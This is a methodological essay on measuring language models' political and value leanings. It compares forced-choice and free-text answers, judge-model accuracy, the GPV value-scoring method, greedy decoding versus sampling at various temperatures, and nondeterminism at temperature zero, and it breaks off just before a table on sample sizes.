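Their direct method is first-token evaluation, with each option's score weighted by its probability. They set the temperature to 1 after comparing several settings. For each model, they averaged the results over 300 combinations of language, instruction, option order, label format and other prompt features, and repeated this at three levels of numerical precision. The test's publisher does not disclose the scoring formula, so the researchers submitted 372 randomly completed questionnaires to its website and worked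 out the weights from the results.

Without the reversed options and labels, a model that always picked the first option could land more than four points from the center on the social axis, on a scale from −10 to 10. With them, it lands at the center, so a score near zero is ambiguous. The smallest Gemma model scored near the center because its answers hardly depended on what the statements meant. They pointed toward the libertarian left 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, compared with 71% on economic statements and 70% on social ones for the largest Gemma model.

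The researchers ran the chat version only in English. The model first wrote a response to the statement. The researchers then added a short cue such as "Final answer key:" and read the probabilities the model assigned to the four options at that point.

Standard chat differed from direct choice by −0.65 points on the economic axis and −0.72 on the social axis, but both confidence intervals included zero. In the Qwen models' "thinking" mode, which writes out reasoning before the response, the differences were −1.91 and −1.54. Only 12 prompt configurations per model matched exactly between the direct and chat experiments, which is too few to show that standard chat and direct choice are equivalent and gives only a rough estimate of the effect of thinking.

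A much larger set of matched runs compares Qwen's thinking mode with its standard chat mode across four model sizes and six conditions, one with no persona and five with political personas. Thinking moved the economic score left by 0.33 points on average, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.56, compared with a gap of 1.26 points between the two modes in the small comparison. The social score moved 0.20 points in the libertarian direction, but that interval included zero. The two comparisons cover different models and conditions, so their results need not match, but the larger one is a reason to give little weight to the figure of −1.91.

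Thinking also shrank the region that the scores covered on the map in all 24 combinations of model and condition, typically by about half. The average position moved as well, so thinking did not simply give a more precise estimate of the same score. These changes may not be due to reasoning alone, because the researchers used the recommended settings for each mode, which differ in temperature, top-p and maximum response length.

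On the economic axis, these shifts are to the left, while most of the changes Röttger and colleagues found were to the right. An evaluator can't correct a forced-choice score by adding a fixed amount for the effect of free text, because even the direction of the effect seems to depend on the models and prompts.

### Agreement between formats in newer studies

The Political Compass Test has been online since 2001, and few people ask a chatbot about its statements word for word. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses political posts that models could plausibly encounter. Its dataset, WorldPOLL, contains 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians from the ruling and opposition camps of 23 countries. The non-English posts are machine-translated.

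For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice prompts. One asked whether it agreed with the post's viewpoint, and the others asked about support, favor, alignment and compatibility. The available answers amounted to "support", "oppose", "neutral" and "not sure". Two more prompts asked for one or two sentences of text, one for a reply to the politician and the other for a comment to accompany a repost. Gemma 3 27B judged each text, giving it one of the same four labels. The models generated everything at temperature 0.

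The most detailed comparison covers 2,000 cases from one model, Gemma 3 12B. In 1,460 of them, at least four of the five multiple-choice prompts produced the same answer. Among these, the multiple-choice answer matched the label of the reply in 59.8% of cases and the label of the comment in 55.4%. All three matched in 48.9%. The paper also reports 75.8% agreement between multiple choice and comments, but it already gives 55.4% for that pair, so the higher figure probably describes replies and comments. If so, the labels of the two short texts matched each other considerably more often than either matched the multiple-choice answer.

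Part of the gap comes from the prompts. The multiple-choice versions allowed a neutral answer, and Gemma 3 12B gave one 22.1% of the time. The reply and comment prompts told the model it was a social media bot and instructed it to "Express a clear opinion". A model that followed both sets of instructions perfectly could be neutral in one format and take a side in the other. The multiple-choice prompts also asked the model to write text, summarizing the post's stance before choosing a label and justifying the choice afterward.

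Osman and colleagues also examined 30 cases of disagreement between formats (90 responses) by hand. Of these responses, 22 expressed only weak or qualified agreement or disagreement, ten missed the post's main claim and nine cited a lack of information. Five were refusals, all to multiple-choice prompts. The judge had mislabeled three replies or comments. Often, then, the model had taken a cautious position that was counted as a side in one format and as neutral in another, so a mismatch did not necessarily mean that it had reversed its position.

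*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat higher agreement. The researchers asked ten models about ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each model rated statements on a five-point scale and answered corresponding open questions in at most 50 words. The open questions did not ask for the model's personal opinion, so they were closer to ordinary requests for information. Three judge models scored each answer on the same five-point scale, and the researchers took the median.

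For the seven open-weight models, the multiple-choice and free-text scores had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of matched cases. If each format independently placed 70% of its answers on one side and 30% on the other, the two would agree 58% of the time by chance. The actual split may be different, but chance agreement makes 70.6% weaker evidence of consistency than it first appears.

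The study mainly tested whether politically loaded wording changes a model's answer, and the effect of the format depended on the kind of wording. One test changed only the terms, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". Free text was more robust to this change, in that fewer answers moved to the opposite side. In the open-weight models, the answer switched sides in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs. For the three closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rates were 7.3% and 1.2%.

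Another test built a political assumption into the question, and here the effect was larger in free text for eight of the ten models. In the multiple-choice version, a model could disagree with the statement that immigration depresses wages. The open version asked how immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers, which prompts the model to explain the claim. A high score may then show that the model went along with the question, not which policy it would favor.

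Some evidence also suggests that the formats often give similar results. Every model in the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues shifted toward the loaded wording under both formats. Röttger and colleagues found no reversal from majority agreement to majority disagreement on roughly two-thirds of their statements. In a small comparison, Debevc and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between standard chat and direct choice. Moore and colleagues (2024) also found relative consistency across formats. These results suggest that the options models select are related to what they write. Errors on individual questions could still be frequent, because a model can change its answers to many items while keeping the same average leaning.

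A forced choice may often give the same answer as short free text when an evaluator wants to know whether a model leans left or right on average. But with a disagreement rate of 30% to 45% between formats, the evaluator can't rely on the selected option alone to claim that the model opposes a particular policy.

### Errors made by the judge

All of these comparisons assume that the scorer reads the text correctly. Researchers have tested their scorers in different ways, on tasks of very different difficulty:

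| Study | Scorer and task | Material checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-4 labels a text "agree", "disagree" or "neither" | 200 responses labeled by hand | 99% correct for Mistral, 100% for GPT-3.5 |
| Osman and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B labels a text "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure" | 35 replies and 35 comments | 31 replies (89%) and 28 comments (80%) correct |
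| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Three judges rate a text from 1 to 5, and the median counts | 200 responses from open-weight models | 80.5% on the same side as human raters, 95.0% within one point |
| Debevc and colleagues | Each model matches its own text to one of four options | Responses that end with an explicit stance | 95.0% match the stated stance |

GPT-4 had the easiest responses to classify, since the prompts had demanded a clear stance and only 5% of the hand-labeled responses took neither side. Human readers labeled 79% of the sample "disagree", so a judge that always answered "disagree" would have been 79% accurate. The classifier that Wang, Ma and colleagues trained was about as accurate as GPT-4, but it only had to identify which listed option a reply had chosen.

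The 95.0% in the study by Debevc and colleagues is narrower than the other figures because it covers only responses in which both the text and the later selection gave an unambiguous answer. It excludes responses that reached no explicit conclusion, which a scorer has to interpret the most. It shows that a model that wrote "Strongly disagree" usually selected "Strongly disagree" afterward. The rate fell to 88.0% for the Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and 75.3% for the one with 1 billion. An automatic word-list search found qualifying language in 28.6% of the models' explanations, though this method can't separate real hesitation from polite phrasing.

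The WorldPOLL checks are closer to the difficult cases but use only 35 texts of each kind, so the 95% confidence intervals for the judge's accuracy are wide, from about 74% to 95% for replies and from about 64% to 90% for comments. The judge's errors lower the measured agreement between formats. If the judge labels 80% of comments correctly and its wrong labels never match the multiple-choice answer by chance, even a perfectly consistent model would show only 80% agreement. The observed 55.4% for comments would then correspond to a true agreement of about 69%. For replies, which the judge labels correctly 89% of the time, the observed 59.8% would correspond to about 68%. Judge error could therefore explain a considerable part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

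Using several judges shows how much the score depends on the choice of judge. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, pairs of judges agreed on the category (for, against or neutral) of 70% to 78% of the open-weight models' answers, but 40% to 58% of the three closed models' answers. The human check covered only answers from open-weight models, so it did not directly test the judges' accuracy on the closed models' answers, where they disagreed most.

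Disagreement between judges affects some measures more than others. The average effect of loaded wording was positive and statistically significant for every model, whichever of the three judges was used alone. But the share of answers from open-weight models that switched sides after a change of terms was 7.8% with one judge, 8.4% with another and 20.5% with the third. A judge that places borderline answers slightly to one side of the midpoint hardly changes the average but can greatly change the number of reversals. Studies that report how often a model's answers switch sides should therefore show the result under more than one judge.

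Random disagreement among the judges also does little to explain the moderate correlation of 0.58 between the two formats. The three judges' scores for the open-weight models' answers had an average pairwise correlation of about 0.75. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of an average of several raters' scores, gives a combined reliability of about 0.90. Correcting for the remaining noise would raise the correlation between formats only to about 0.61. This estimate is rough because the study used the median score instead of the average, and it doesn't account for mistakes that all three judges share.

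If a judge must reduce a free response to a single label, the forced choice has moved from the model to the judge, and even a perfectly accurate judge may discard much of what the free response added. In one WorldPOLL post, a politician calls on Spain to break its alliances with the United States, starting with NATO, after an American attack on Venezuela. The model replied that it understood the concern and that diplomacy should come first, but that leaving such partnerships was not necessarily the answer. Human readers classed this as weak disagreement. A judge that can return only "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure" would probably choose "oppose", and might give the same label to a reply that defended the attack. Both labels would be defensible, but the score would no longer show that the first reply agreed with the politician's aim and rejected only the means.

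A more detailed scoring form could preserve some of this information. The WorldPOLL judge labels both unclear texts and texts with mixed views "not sure", although a clearly argued mixed view is a meaningful answer. Separate fields for direction, strength and conditions would distinguish the two. Each field would need its own check, because agreement on direction does not guarantee agreement on strength or conditions. Debevc and colleagues found that automated judges agreed on the broad stance of a response but not on more subjective qualities, such as directness or consistency of reasoning.

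### Scoring the values in each statement

An evaluator can divide a text into separate claims and score each one, instead of asking a judge for one verdict on the whole text. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), for values like achievement, security or benevolence.

GPV first splits a long text into segments. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo in their study, rewrites each segment as short statements that express a value and make sense on their own, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." The authors call these statements perceptions. A second model, a version of Llama 3 8B that they trained for the task, then estimates whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value. For a statement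 *s* and a value *v*, the score is

$$w(v, s) = p(\text{support} \mid v, s) - p(\text{oppose} \mid v, s)$$

which ranges from −1 to 1. The statement counts only if its probability of being relevant exceeds 0.5 and the model classifies it as supporting or opposing the value. Otherwise it has no score for that value, which differs from a score of zero. The overall score for a value is the average over all the statements that count.

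A text can receive scores on several values at once, and researchers can choose those values after the model has written it. For example, a response about work and spare time might support achievement in one sentence and pleasure in the next. A judge that labels the response "disagree" would record neither. This scoring also works on text that wasn't written in answer to a survey question.

The final average can still hide a conflict. Suppose one response contains three statements that score 0.9, 0.7 and −0.8 for achievement, and another contains three that score 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Both average 0.27, although the first contains strong support and strong opposition and the second contains only mild support. GPV computes the individual scores before averaging them, so an evaluator can also report their spread.

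Ye and colleagues tested the scoring model on 200 items related to 50 values that they had kept out of its training data. It classified relevance correctly in 90.0% of cases and direction in 91.5%, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo with the same prompt. Of the 200 items, 146 supported their value, so a model that always answered "supports" would have scored 73% on direction. The step that extracts statements also introduces errors. Human annotators found that the statements met the researchers' criteria in just over 85% of cases. The scoring model can't correctly score a statement that GPT-3.5 Turbo has left out or distorted, so the scoring model's accuracy overstates the accuracy of the whole procedure.

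The researchers then compared GPV with two survey-like methods on 17 language models. One used psychological questionnaires, and the other, ValueBench, turned questionnaire items into questions a user might ask a model. For GPV, the models wrote free responses to questions designed to bring out their values. In psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, some values tend to go together, such as self-direction and stimulation, while others conflict, such as power and benevolence. Both survey-like methods produced positive correlations between nearly all values, as if some models rated everything higher. GPV produced positive correlations between compatible values and negative ones between conflicting values, as the theory predicts.

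The same pattern appeared in four pairs of closely related values from different theories, such as indulgence and hedonism. The average correlation within a pair was 0.57 with GPV, 0.21 with the questionnaires and −0.01 with ValueBench, although ValueBench did better than GPV on one pair. The scoring model has itself learned which values go together, which Ye and colleagues suggest as one reason for the coherent results. If so, part of the structure may come from the scorer, and a close match with human theory does not prove that the 17 models have values organized in the same way.

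Their last test compared how well each method predicted the relative safety of the 17 models on SALAD-Bench, a collection of prompts that test for harmful responses. A simple classifier based on GPV scores was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for ValueBench and 56.7% for the questionnaires. But accuracy varied widely, with standard deviations of 14 to 26 percentage points across repeated splits of the data, and the researchers reported results for each method's best-performing value theory. GPV also had an advantage because it scored the models' responses to 100 prompts from the same collection, while the questionnaires included no such prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of GPV's lead came from scoring free text rather than from scoring responses to the kind of prompts used to measure safety.

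GPV's results on human writing are another reason for caution. Ye and colleagues applied it to 791 blogs and compared its scores with those from an established dictionary method, which counts words associated with each value. For the four broadest groups of values, the two methods' scores for the same group correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. Ye and colleagues attribute some disagreements to the dictionary, which can miss an implied value or count a word that refers to someone other than the writer. This is plausible, but correlations so close to zero are weak evidence that GPV measures the same values. A researcher who uses GPV on language models would need to check both the statements it extracts and the scores it assigns against human judgments on a sample of those models' responses.

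## Choosing between greedy decoding and sampling

Researchers also have to choose between greedy decoding and sampling, whether the model answers with a digit or an essay. This choice can change which model looks closest to a given population, and even which population a given model looks closest to.

### What greedy decoding leaves out

Greedy decoding hides how strongly a model favors its top option, and it can also make small changes look large. If an update lowers a model's probability of agreeing from 51% to 49% on a two-option question, the recorded answer switches from "agree" to "disagree". A drop from 95% to 55% is twenty times as large but leaves the recorded answer unchanged.

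A single sampled reply doesn't solve the problem, since the next run may give a different answer.

The loss is easy to measure when a study compares a model's answers with the full distribution of human answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *q(o)* is the share of the model's answers that choose option *o*, and *p(o)* is the share of people who choose it, then

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{o} q(o)\,\ln\frac{q(o)}{p(o)}$$

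and options that the model never chooses add nothing to the sum. Imagine a question on which people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, and a model whose probabilities are exactly the same. Its KL divergence from the human answers is 0. Greedy decoding reduces the model to the 40% option, and the divergence becomes −ln 0.4, or 0.92. For comparison, the largest divergence that Libovický found between two of six countries was 0.44, for Germany and Iran. A perfect copy of a population can therefore look more foreign to it than any of those countries do to one another.

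### Four models and 143 survey questions

Libovický measured how the decoder affected the answers of LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B to 143 questions from the seventh round of the World Values Survey. Libovický left out questions about income, health and personal experience, which the models would probably have declined to answer, and replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life". Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so its earlier answers were in the context for later ones. Libovický treated each sampled conversation as equivalent to one human respondent, whereas greedy decoding produces only one conversation per model and prompt type.

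The table shows the distance between the models' answers to the English prompts and the answers of American respondents. "Direct" prompts asked for only a number, and "reasoning" prompts asked for a step-by-step justification before the number.

| Model and prompt | MSD, greedy | MSD, sampled | KL, greedy | KL, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, direct | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 |
| LLaMA 3, reasoning | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 |
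| Mistral, direct | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, reasoning | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 |
| EuroLLM, direct | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, direct | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasoning | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 |

Greedy decoding gave a higher mean squared difference (MSD) than sampling in all eight comparisons. The gap ranged from 0.005 for EuroLLM with reasoning to 0.166 for Mistral with reasoning. With sampling, Mistral's reasoned answers were about as far from the American averages as British averages are from Czech ones. With greedy decoding, its answers to the same prompt were four times as far from the American averages as Iranian averages are.

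The ranking of the models also changes. With reasoning prompts, Mistral is third of four under greedy decoding and first under sampling. With direct prompts, Qwen is first under greedy decoding and last under sampling, though only 0.001 behind LLaMA 3.

The decoding method can even change which country a model's answers are closest to. Mistral's sampled answers with reasoning were closest to the United States, while its greedy answers were closest to China and farthest from the United States. The greedy answers did not closely resemble China's either, since their distance of 0.152 is more than twice the largest gap between any two of the six countries. Qwen's direct answers are a less extreme case. They were closest to the United Kingdom under greedy decoding (0.068) and to China under sampling (0.065), and both distances are small.

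These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and Libovický gives no confidence intervals, so a gap of 0.005 may be noise. The pattern is also less uniform in other languages. For example, when LLaMA 3 answered the direct prompts in German, both decoding methods gave an MSD of 0.084 from the American averages.

For KL divergence, the paper's text contradicts its table. Libovický writes that the sampled values are often two to three times higher than the greedy ones. In the table, the greedy value is higher in seven of the eight cases, and for the direct prompts it is 2.3 times as high for Mistral and 2.7 times as high for EuroLLM. Libovický may have swapped the two decoding methods in that sentence.

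LLaMA 3 with direct prompts is the one exception, and it is also an exception in German and Czech. Greedy decoding can lower the KL divergence when a model's less probable answers are ones that few people give. If people split 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% across four options and the model splits 40%, 10%, 25% and 25%, the divergence is 0.51 for the model's full distribution and 0.36 for its modal answer alone. It falls because greedy decoding removes the half of the model's answers that are on the two options few people chose. A lower value under greedy decoding can therefore hide a real difference between the model and the population.

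Which decoder brings a model closer to people can also depend on whether the distance is measured by MSD or KL divergence. EuroLLM's reasoned answers in German had a lower MSD from the German averages under sampling (0.179) than under greedy decoding (0.393), but their KL divergence was higher under sampling (1.21 compared with 1.08).

### Greedy decoding after written reasoning

Asking for reasoning roughly doubled the MSD of Mistral and Qwen under greedy decoding but lowered it under sampling. Libovický concludes that reasoning helps mainly when combined with sampling. This does not hold for all four models, since reasoning lowered EuroLLM's MSD from 0.165 to 0.130 under greedy decoding and raised it from 0.059 to 0.125 under sampling.

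Part of the explanation may be that greedy decoding does not necessarily return a model's most probable conclusion when the model writes a justification first. Its early token choices commit the model to one line of argument. For example, a model might open its justification in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. If the 40% opening always leads to "agree" and the other two always lead to "disagree", the model disagrees in 60% of replies sampled at temperature 1, but greedy decoding produces "agree" every time.

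In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave Qwen2-7B-Instruct an arithmetic problem about how many of ten karate classes a boy could miss before the price per class attended became too high. The greedy reply was correct, but 89% of 128 sampled replies were wrong. A reader who saw only the greedy reply would have credited the model with an answer it rarely gives when sampled. The same can happen with a moral or political question, where no answer key would show which reply was unusual.

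### Averaging before or after squaring

Greedy decoding does not always give a higher MSD than sampling. When a model gives several answers to a question, the researcher can average the answers and then square the gap from the human mean, or square each answer's gap and then average the squares. The two methods can give very different results.

Let *X* be the model's answer in a random reply, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, let *μ* be its average, and let *h* be the human mean. Writing *X* − *h* as (*X* − *μ*) + (*μ* − *h*) and squaring gives

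$$(X-h)^2 = (X-\mu)^2 + 2(X-\mu)(\mu-h) + (\mu-h)^2$$

The average of *X* − *μ* is zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over many replies:

$$E[(X-h)^2] = (E[X]-h)^2 + \text{Var}(X)$$

Averaging first leaves only the squared gap between the two means. Squaring first adds the variance of the model's answers, which penalizes a model for varied answers even if their average is exactly right. Greedy answers have no variance, so both procedures give them the same score.

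The survey item about putting work before spare time shows how much the choice of decoding method matters. On its five-point scale, Americans' answers have a rescaled mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.073. The sampled toy model in the table has probabilities of 64% for "4", 20% for "3", 14% for "2" and 2% for "5" at temperature 1.

| Source of the answers | Average, then square | Square, then average |
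|---|---|---|
| Always "4" (the toy model under greedy decoding) | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| The toy model, sampled | 0.005 | 0.041 |
| An exact copy of the American answers | 0 | 0.073 |
| Random picks from 1 to 5 | 0.004 | 0.129 |

Sampling makes the toy model look closer to Americans if the researcher averages before squaring, but farther away if the researcher squares first. Squaring first also makes a constant answer of "4" look closer to the American public than an exact copy of it does, so it is a poor way to compare a model with a population whose members disagree.

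Libovický probably averaged the model's sampled scores before squaring their difference from the human averages, although the description, which refers to "the scores sampled from the model", could also mean that each score's difference was squared separately. In that case, Mistral's MSD of 0.022 would be at least as large as the average variance of its answers, so their typical standard deviation could be at most about 0.15. But the American answers to the work item have a standard deviation of 0.27, and Mistral's low KL divergence of 0.26 suggests that its answers were spread out similarly to people's.

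A model can also get a low MSD by answering at random, because the average of many different answers usually lies inside the scale, as do most human means. Random picks from 1 to 5 average 3, close to the American mean of 3.25. Their MSD on the work item is 0.004, slightly lower than the sampled toy model's. KL divergence has the same weakness. On this item, random picks have a divergence of 0.19 from the American answers, compared with 1.03 for always giving the most common American answer.

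Libovický concludes that greedy decoding can underestimate a model's average agreement with people. This accurately describes the measured distances, but some of the improvement under sampling could come simply from the answers being more spread out. The paper compares the models with countries but not with random answers. A random baseline on the same 143 questions would show how much of Mistral's low distance reflects the content of its answers.

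### Uncertainty that returns as prompt sensitivity

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers to any one prompt more consistent, but it can make them less consistent across prompts. Debevc and colleagues separated these two kinds of variation in their study of the Political Compass Test. Because they calculated scores directly from the probabilities of the four options, they could obtain the average and the variance for each prompt without drawing any samples. They then applied the law of total variance:

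$$\text{Var}(C) = E_s[\text{Var}(C \mid s)] + \text{Var}_s(E[C \mid s])$$

Here *C* is the score on one axis, and *s* is a particular combination of language, wording, option order and other prompt features. The term before the plus sign, which Debevc and colleagues call response entropy, is the variance of the score under a fixed prompt, averaged over all prompts. The term after the plus sign, prompt sensitivity, measures how far the average score moves from one prompt to another.

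Response entropy can be large on this test. Under the weights that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, the scores of a respondent who picked every option at random would have a standard deviation of 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, on a scale from −10 to 10. The economic score varies more because it depends on only 18 statements, each of which carries more weight.

Temperature moves variance from one term to the other, as a hypothetical example with one statement and two wordings shows. "Agree" counts as 1 and "disagree" as 0, and at temperature 1 the model agrees with probability 55% under wording A and 45% under wording B.

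| Temperature | "Agree" under A | "Agree" under B | Response entropy | Prompt sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.2475 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 0.2402 | 0.0098 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 0.1045 | 0.1455 |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.2500 |

The total variance is 0.25 in every row. At temperature 1, almost all of it comes from variation in the model's answers to the same wording, and the choice of wording hardly matters. Under greedy decoding, the model looks completely certain under each wording, and its answer seems to depend entirely on which wording the researcher chose. A study that used only wording A would report "agree" with no sign of uncertainty.

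The total variance stays constant here only because the model favors "agree" under one wording and "disagree" under the other by the same margin. If the model had a 95% chance of agreeing under one wording and a 90% chance under the other, greedy decoding would return "agree" both times and the variance would fall to zero. Greedy decoding hides the most variation on questions where the model is nearly undecided.

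Debevc and colleagues measured the same quantities at temperatures from 0 to 2 for the four largest of their eight Gemma and Qwen models. As the temperature fell, total variation stayed roughly flat, while response entropy shrank and sensitivity to the prompt grew. The Qwen models showed this shift clearly. At temperature 0, they were more sensitive to the prompt on the social axis than on the economic axis, the reverse of the usual order. The Gemma models' curves were much flatter, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence from training. Lowering the temperature changes little if a model already puts nearly all its probability on one option.

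They recommend temperature 1, partly because they say it maximizes the political signal, which is the distance between the average positions of the personas they assigned to the models. But they also report that the signal declined steadily as the temperature rose, which puts the maximum at 0, not 1. A better reason is that temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, while any other value changes them before the measurement begins. Temperature 1 also avoids inflating prompt sensitivity.

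Averaging greedy answers over many prompts doesn't recover the answer probabilities that greedy decoding discards. If a model agrees with probability 55% under each of 300 wordings, its greedy answers average 100% agreement.

Sampling at a low temperature has some of the same problems. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1 in a study of the travel destinations that models name for different airports and personas. The entropy of the answers rose with temperature in all six settings, and the share of the five most common answers fell. The width of a sampled distribution therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model, so a study that reports the spread of a model's opinions has to report the temperature too.

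### Arguments for greedy decoding

Greedy decoding makes an experiment easier to repeat, because another researcher with the same weights and software can check individual answers as well as averages. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of how configuration choices affect benchmark results, lists seven steps that use a random seed, but notes that the seed has no effect on text generation because the temperature is 0.

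Greedy decoding also saves computation, which matters for a study with many models, languages and prompt wordings. One greedy conversation takes about a hundredth of the computation of a hundred sampled ones. With a fixed budget, a researcher may learn more from one greedy answer to each of 50 wordings than from 50 sampled answers to a single wording. For one-token answers from open-weight models, however, reading the probabilities of all the options takes no more computation than greedy decoding and gives their whole distribution.

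Finally, the modal answer is the right quantity for some questions. Debevc and colleagues used it to test whether a model's answers to separate statements point in the same political direction. Temperature doesn't change which option is most probable. Compressing a model to lower numerical precision can make its probabilities sharper or flatter, but this has little effect on the modal answer. Debevc and colleagues found that their measures changed by at most 0.05 across three levels of precision.

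Temperature is guaranteed to preserve the model's most common answer only when the model answers immediately. When the model writes out its reasoning first, temperature can change the most common final answer as well as how often the model departs from it. In the example with three openings, the most common final answer at temperature 1 is "disagree". At temperature 0.25, the agreeing opening has a probability of 58%, so the most common final answer becomes "agree".

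The preference for greedy decoding comes partly from tests of ability, where it often gives better scores. In 2024, Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 sampled runs at temperature 1. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and 31.8% on average with sampling. Greedy decoding gave higher scores on most of the tests, except AlpacaEval, a set of mostly simple open-ended requests. The choice of decoding method could also change rankings. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, Qwen2-7B scored higher than Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lower on average with sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

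On multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of the MMLU exam, they found that the standard deviation between sampled runs was at most 0.7 percentage points for every model. This gives only limited reassurance for surveys, because the figure describes the total score over 3,000 questions. Individual answers can change often while the total stays almost the same, since a model can get different questions wrong in each run.

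The comparison with ability tests is also limited because value questions have no correct answer. A sampled reply that gets a programming problem wrong is a failure, so it makes sense to prefer a decoder that avoids it. On a value question, a reply that the model gives 30% of the time is part of what the survey is meant to measure. Greedy decoding suits a researcher who wants to know a model's most probable answer, but not one who wants to know how often users would get that answer or how closely the model's answers match the spread of opinion in a country.

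### Temperature zero in practice

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers sent Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

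The cause is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so it is random from the user's point of view. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one has the higher probability, and all the later text depends on that token.

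Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With BF16, a common number format that keeps two to three significant digits, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the combinations. With the more precise FP32 format, the variation almost disappeared.

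Under greedy decoding, rounding errors are more likely to change a long survey reply than a short one. A one-digit answer involves a single choice of token, so rounding can change it only when the top two options are nearly tied. If their probabilities are 51% and 49%, their raw scores differ by 0.04, which can be less than the rounding error in BF16. A long justification, which is closer to ordinary use, involves hundreds of token choices, and a near-tie at any of them can send the argument in another direction.

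Software can remove the variation, but it makes the model run more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab designed calculations to give the same result for any batch size, and with them all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the time for 1,000 shorter requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a version built into SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

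The SGLang version also accepts a random seed for each request, which makes sampling repeatable at temperatures above 0. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a sampled reply is as determined as a greedy one once the seed, model, prompt and numerical environment are fixed. A researcher who runs an open-weight model can therefore sample hundreds of replies and let others reproduce every one. In a commercial service, a seed usually can't remove the effects of batching and other server conditions.

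Some recent Claude models, including Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, don't allow greedy decoding. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* states that the temperature must be 1.0 or unset and that top-p must be at least 0.99, which also rules out Libovický's sampling settings. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that Fable 5.1 has the same limits and that users can't turn off its thinking, so it may reason before giving even a one-digit answer.

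Some services ignore unsupported sampling settings without returning an error message. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that this model no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k and that the settings "will be ignored". It gives the same notice for Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher who requests temperature 0 for these models through OpenRouter would receive sampled replies and could unknowingly publish them as greedy results. Sending the same prompt several times is a quick check, since frequent differences between short answers suggest that the setting had no effect.

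Claude Fable 5 therefore cannot be tested the way Tao and colleagues tested their models, with one run of each prompt at temperature 0. A study comparing it with older or open-weight models would have to sample from all of them at temperature 1. Otherwise, the results would mix differences between models with differences in decoding.

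## Deciding how many responses to sample

The number of responses to sample at temperature 1 depends on the claim they are meant to support. One response per question can be enough to estimate a model's average leaning over a long questionnaire, but estimating how far the model's answers are from those of a country's population can take hundreds.

### What one response can show

Suppose a model agrees with a statement with probability 0.6 and disagrees otherwise. A single response gives the less common answer 40% of the time. Two researchers who each draw one response will get different answers in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases, close to the 50% expected if both answers were equally likely.

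With *n* independent responses, the share that agree estimates the probability *p* with a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. At 100 responses the standard error is 0.049 and the interval is about ±0.10, so the researcher would typically report something like "60%, give or take ten points". Halving the margin takes four times as many responses.

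The table applies this to the same model. Its last column is for a different question, on which one option has a probability of 10%. The numbers of responses are odd to avoid ties.

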